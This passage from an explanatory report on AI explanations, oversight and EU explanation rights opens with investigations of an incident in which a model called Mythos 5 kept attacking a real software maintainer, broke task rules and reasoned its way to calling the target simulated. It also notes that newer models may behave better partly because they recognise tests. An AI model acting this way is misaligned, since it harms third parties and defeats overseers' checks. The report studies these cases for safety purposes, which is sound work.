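After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 reruns, though preparing the next step was enough to count as continuing. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. As in Anthropic's experiments, evidence about the target changed what the model said much more than what it did, while an explicit statement usually stopped the attack.

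The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm real people, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said it would. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

#### How strong the case for motivated reasoning is

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that its conclusions depended partly on whether those conclusions let it finish the task. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file in their projects. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes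 that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. The researchers also point out that every invalid argument favoured continuing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, so a model that gave the right answer had good arguments available and little need for bad ones. The number of invalid arguments therefore also partly measures how often a model gave the wrong answer.

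The change over time is more convincing. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed the tool outputs from those 25 reruns and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 reruns and supported a link in only one. Anthropic had found a similar drift before the first compaction in its own incident.

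The two investigations are not fully independent because the teams shared and discussed their findings. The Institute's study also relies heavily on models' reasoning and answers, which the researchers say they have no clear way to verify. They also say they could not have analysed the incident without the chain of thought.

### What neither investigation could explain

The causes of the biased reasoning remain unknown. Anthropic found examples of it in its training data, but the rate did not increase during the training runs it examined. Adding more training on good conduct reduced the bias on a separate test, which suggests a remedy but does not identify the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reached convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training process. The lack of an increase in the runs Anthropic examined counts against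 the simplest version of that idea.

Task difficulty explains only part of the behaviour. In some of UK AISI's runs, mistaken instructions made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. But UK AISI found that the model also broke the rules in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

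The reason newer models behave better is also in dispute. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and the Institute's study, released the same day, both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models were much less aggressive. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while the Institute cannot rule out that the newer models recognized the tests.

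The Institute's figures fit either explanation. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that the task might be a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, much less often than the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models did. Separating the two explanations would require a test that the newer models don't recognize as a test.

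Finally, nobody has established what Mythos 5 believed when it attacked. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, but doubts that the model fully believed its claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic has published the record of the run so that other researchers can test their own explanations.

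## Deciding how far to rely on an explanation

The airline's supervisor will rarely have time for an investigation like Anthropic's. They usually have one explanation and a few minutes to make a decision. How much evidence they need depends on the decision, but they also have to allow for how a convincing explanation can make a check seem unnecessary.

### What explanations do to people's judgement

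Explanations may not help people notice an AI's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested people on three tasks at which the AI was about as accurate as they were. Seeing the AI's answers improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

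In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues tested 199 people. Some used designs that made them think before accepting an answer, for example by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

One possible reason, which Afroogh and colleagues quote from earlier research, is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content. They also cite studies in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones. The medical evidence they cite is less clear. In a study of 457 clinicians, a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. That figure combines the effects of the biased predictions and the explanations, so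 it doesn't show that the explanations did any harm.

#### Separating the explanation from the answer

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how an AI's answer and an explanation of that answer affected people's accuracy and confidence. In the study, 27 students were given visual puzzles, each a grid of nine panels with one missing. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw the explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81.

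In a second experiment, 100 students, split into five groups of 20, solved ten puzzles each. The AI was wrong on four of the ten. Students who saw a fluent explanation written by a language model rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 such cases (16.2%). Students who instead saw the probability the AI gave to each option did so in 30 of 80 (37.5%).

The difference is large but uncertain. The first version of the paper reported a significant overall difference in recovery from errors (p < .001), but it gave the same test statistic, 50.55, for accuracy. The test also covered six groups, so it seems to have included the students who had no AI help and a decision rule that the researchers calculated afterwards.

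The revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gives p = .055, which is not quite significant at the usual .05 level. The two groups also saw predictions from different models, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

A third experiment, with 80 students, used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

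| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the fluent explanations did best on every measure, and students who read them were more accurate than the AI. The probabilities were less useful because the language model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. People can use a confidence figure to spot errors only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong.

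The first version also concluded that trust and perceived clarity are poor predictors of performance. Its averages don't support this very well, since in both group experiments students were most accurate with the kind of help they trusted most.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment with 208 people in which neither explanations of an AI's verdict nor explanations of its uncertainty significantly changed people's confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. Teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to adopt correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. They tended to judge advice by surface signals such as quotations, although the quality of the reasoning was a better guide.

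These experiments show that feeling more confident after reading an explanation is weak evidence that the AI is right, though they don't support a general rule that explanations cause over-reliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a similar finding, that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

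*In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. A line drawn through a maze does this well. Finding the way out may take several minutes, but anyone can quickly follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

A simple calculation shows why the cost of checking matters. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss if nobody catches it and c the cost of the check. The check is worth making if

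c < p · d · L.

Suppose 2% of the airline agent's cancellations are wrong, each wrong cancellation costs $400, and a check catches 90% of them. A check then saves $7.20 on average. If the supervisor has to search the whole conversation, the check takes ten minutes and, at $60 an hour, costs $10, which is more than it saves. If the explanation points to the booking record and the customer's request, the supervisor can compare them in one minute for $1.

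But an explanation can also make an error seem less likely without making it easier to find. If a reassuring paragraph convinces the supervisor that only 0.2% of cancellations are wrong, the check appears to save just 72 cents, and they may skip even the one-minute comparison.

This view fits the results of Cohen and colleagues. A reader can compare an explanation of a logic question with the passage line by line, but has to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. They suggest this as one reason for the difference, but the experiments also differed in their models and explanations, so the results can't isolate its effect.

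An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check an answer. If each step of a proof is valid, the conclusion follows even if the model reached it another way. Such a proof is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the answer is right, but a developer or investigator needs to know what produced it.

### Fixing an agent

A developer can follow leads that may be wrong because a repair can be tested. If LIME wrongly identifies the order of the records as the cause of a failure, reruns will show the mistake. The developer loses some time and computation, but the agent is unchanged.

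The developer has to test a repair on more than the original failure. Fetching the June record last would help a customer who wants to cancel the June trip, but it might harm one who wants to cancel the trip whose record is fetched first, so the test conversations need to include both kinds of customer. Letting ordinary code choose the booking might be a better repair. If that works for both, the developer doesn't need to know exactly how the model confused the two bookings.

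A poor explanation can still waste a lot of time. Afroogh and colleagues describe a model that used doctors' requests to choose protocols for brain scans. When researchers deleted the words that an attribution method ranked highest, the model did much worse, which suggested that the ranking was faithful. But experts found that the method often missed medically important words and favoured generic ones. The model might have been relying on the wrong words, the attribution might have been incomplete, or the deletion test might have been inadequate.

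Afroogh and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust such explanations, since a developer now has two systems to debug. The developer could change one of the medically important words and see whether the model chooses a different protocol. If it does, the model uses that word and the attribution missed it.

### Approving an action

Someone who approves an agent's action has to decide before seeing its consequences. They need to know what the action will do, whether the customer asked for it, whether the rules allow it and whether anyone can undo it. The agent's account is a poor source for this, because it may repeat the error that led to the action.

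Before an agent cancels a booking, ordinary code could look up the booking named in the proposed call and block the call if the booking's dates didn't match the customer's request. Afroogh and colleagues recommend this kind of automatic enforcement while an agent is running, and audit trails that nobody can secretly alter. They argue that explanations of a single model miss hazards that arise when several agents and tools interact.

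People may be tempted to rely on the agent's confidence instead of such a check. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions on the visual puzzles would have been if the AI had decided whenever its two most probable options differed widely in probability, and the student had decided otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for students who saw the probabilities. The researchers treat this only as a benchmark because they calculated it from answers those students had already given.

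Checking the model's confidence might not have prevented the wrong cancellation. The agent only had to copy the identifier from its note, so the model probably assigned that identifier a very high probability. Any uncertainty would have appeared several steps earlier, when the agent wrote the note.

If a person has to approve the action, the order in which they see information may matter too. Before showing which booking the agent chose to cancel, the approval screen could ask the reviewer which one they expect it to choose, an approach based on work by Buçinca and colleagues. Afroogh and colleagues suggest asking reviewers why the AI might be wrong. Both questions take time and may annoy people, so an airline might use them only for expensive actions that it cannot reverse.

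These checks catch only errors that someone thought to look for. Comparing dates, for example, would not reveal that the customer had misunderstood the cancellation fee. An explanation that lists the agent's assumptions can help. If it includes the assumption that the fare is refundable, the reviewer can check the fare, whether or not that assumption influenced the agent.

### Establishing what happened in an incident

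An incident report may determine who pays, who loses a contract or whether an agent goes back into service. Engineers can test whether a repair works, but an investigator has to identify what caused one past event, which nobody can repeat exactly. Using several methods that could fail in different ways is therefore much better than relying on one.

Suppose one supporting result raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 80%. A second supporting result from an equally good independent method would raise it to 94%. If the second method repeats the first one's mistakes, the probability would stay at 80%.

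The agent's answer, a summary of its chain of thought and another model's reading of the log may all depend on the same misleading text, so they are not independent evidence. People can easily miss this. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the rate at which teams abandoned their own correct answer rose from 1.7% to more than 10% when AIs agreed on a wrong one.

Different parts of a finding also need different evidence. For the wrong cancellation, an investigator might have to support these claims:

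| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agent cancelled the May booking with the identifier from its note | The log and the booking system |
| The customer approved only the June cancellation | The exact message the customer saw and their reply |
| The order of the records made the error more likely | Reruns that change only the order |
| The model copied the last identifier instead of confusing the two trips | An experiment that changes the model's activations |

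The first two claims may be enough to decide that the airline owes the customer a ticket. The third can guide a repair. If the developer won't test the fourth, the report should not draw a conclusion about the mechanism.

### Contesting a decision

The customer who lost the May booking can contest the cancellation without knowing anything about the model. They approved a message with June dates, and the log shows that the agent cancelled a flight in May. A customer has a harder task if the airline's scoring model refused their refund claim, because no single record shows a mistake. They may need to know why the model refused the claim, and the explanation comes from the airline, which saves money if the refusal stands.

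Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base their argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* on this conflict of interest. Developers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation, while a company defending a decision wants one that the customer can't challenge. The company also has little reason to be truthful in a one-shot exchange, since a person who gives bad explanations normally loses trust only if others can test the explanations and come back.

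The company can influence the explanation without inventing anything, because explanation methods disagree and it can choose the method, the settings and the data the customer is compared with. In a small example from Bordt and colleagues with two groups of people, comparing the customer with everyone instead of just their own group moved almost all of the SHAP score from one feature to another.

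Counterfactual explanations leave room for choice too. On a credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. A bank could mention only a change that is hard to make or hard to dispute. The choice of model also affects which counterfactuals work. Fewer than half of those that worked for a model made of many decision trees also worked for a logistic regression, even when the two models had made the same decision.

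Companies can also manipulate explanations deliberately, and a customer is unlikely to notice either kind of influence by looking at the explanation. For one medical dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a classifier trained on random labels.

A precise enough question about a model's decision has one answer, which doesn't depend on the explanation method. For example, the refund model either would or wouldn't have approved a claim filed ten days earlier. Bordt and colleagues conclude that complicated models have no unique true reason for a decision, which goes too far for questions like this. But the airline still chooses which questions to answer.

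An outside examiner has to query the model to confirm that an explanation matches it. Bordt and colleagues therefore recommend that examiners use this access to test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the model treats different groups, rather than rely on the company's explanations. These tests may resemble explanation methods, but the examiner chooses them. An individual customer would usually need a regulator or court to arrange the tests, and Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish which legal requirements can be tested this way.

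In a 2025 review for Jotwell, Price summarizes a related objection from legal scholarship, Babic and Cohen's argument that post-hoc explanations are "insincere" because they give a plausible reason that may not be the real one. Someone refused parole can't tell from such a reason what to change before the next hearing, and no one can use it to establish whether the rule behind the decision was racist or sexist.

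Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, likewise argue that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a decision process is fair. In their example, two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group are both approved, but the model penalizes one more heavily for debt. An examiner could test whether the model uses the recorded group directly by changing only that field and rerunning the model, but this would not reveal whether the model uses an address as a stand-in for the group.

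#### The European rights to an explanation

The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, people have the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Bordt and colleagues explain that scholars long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation used the word "explanation" only in its introductory recitals, which are not binding in the same way as its articles.

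In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it does. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment judged her unable to pay. In its explanation, the credit company said little more than that it had given certain personal data equal weight. The information it sent her showed a very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

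The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Without understanding the reasons for a decision, they could not fully exercise their right to contest it. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement.

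The words "actually applied" appear to require an explanation to be faithful as well as plausible. A LIME explanation that misdescribes the refund model would probably not meet that requirement, even if it were clear. But the Court also wants the explanation to be short enough for the customer to understand, and a short explanation of a complicated model has to leave things out.

According to heise's *ECJ*, a news report on the judgment, it may be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. An examiner can check such a statement by rerunning the model, but the airline can still choose which of many true counterfactuals to give, a discretion that worries Bordt and colleagues. Customers would be better protected if they could name the changes they wanted tested.

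Companies can't avoid the duty just by claiming trade secrets. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* explains that a company must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. That could also let someone outside the company compare the explanation with the model.

A later ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), limits access requests in general. The Court held that a company may refuse a request as abusive if the person made it only to claim compensation afterwards. The person in that case had signed up for an optician's newsletter and asked for access to their data 13 days later. A customer who wants to understand and contest a refused refund has a different purpose.

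Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on listed high-risk systems. The list covers fields such as education and employment, so an airline's refund model may well fall outside it. The timing is also unsettled. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the rules for these listed systems apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same list but is in a different part of the Act, so people who invoke it before then may face a dispute about whether it applies yet.

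Two national courts have already asked the Court of Justice about Article 86. One of them, in Bulgaria, asked what a consumer may find out from a service provider (*Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)*, Official Journal, 2025). Smith argued in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026), that neither case could yet succeed under Article 86.

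### Replacing explanation with verification

Afroogh and colleagues propose that developers and regulators verify the outputs of black-box systems instead of trying to make the systems understandable to users. They compare this to medicine, where doctors have safely used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades because trials showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how. Patients rely on doctors and pharmacists without knowing the chemistry.

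For AI, they envisage standard tests for each field, expert panels to review outputs, certificates that record how a system performed under controlled conditions, and networks of specialists who keep challenging its results. Users would rely on systems that experts had verified.

Afroogh and colleagues argue that having experts check the explanations would not fix their underlying faults. An expert who approves an unfaithful explanation only makes the misinformation more credible. They also argue that any surrogate that is not completely faithful needs a further model to explain how it relates to the original, and so on without end.

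The infinite regress argument is the weakest part of their case. A developer can run the surrogate and the original on the same inputs and measure how often they differ, without needing another explanation. An expert can likewise check a counterfactual by rerunning the agent.

Verification is the better approach for approving actions, and a company should test an agent before deploying it. But the comparison with medicine is limited because a tablet of acetaminophen will contain the same drug next year, while an airline may change its agent's model, instructions or tools every month. Each change could invalidate the earlier tests.

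A model can also produce good outputs by a bad method, which the outputs alone may not reveal. Afroogh and colleagues mention models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that turned out to detect patterns in how hospital staff worked instead of signs of the disease. Such a model could pass an accuracy test in one hospital and fail in another with different routines. Experts would be more likely to anticipate this if they knew what the model relied on.

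Experts also have limited time, and they can miss an AI's errors, as the clinicians misled by a biased AI did. If specialists had to work out every answer themselves, the AI would save them little effort. The LSAT results suggest that a good explanation can make their checks more effective, so verification may sometimes need explanations.

The proposal helps least when someone wants to know about a single decision. If the refund model is certified as right 95% of the time, a customer still can't know whether their claim is among the other 5%. An expert could review the claim and correct a mistake, which may be all the customer wants. But if the expert upholds the refusal without giving reasons, the customer has nothing specific to dispute.

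The Court of Justice may have to consider whether an expert satisfies the right to an explanation under Article 86 by verifying an AI's result using professional skill and experience. EU Law Radar, a website that follows European cases, lists this among the questions in case C-245/25. Even if the answer is yes, the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling would still entitle people to an explanation under the GDPR when a decision is fully automated.
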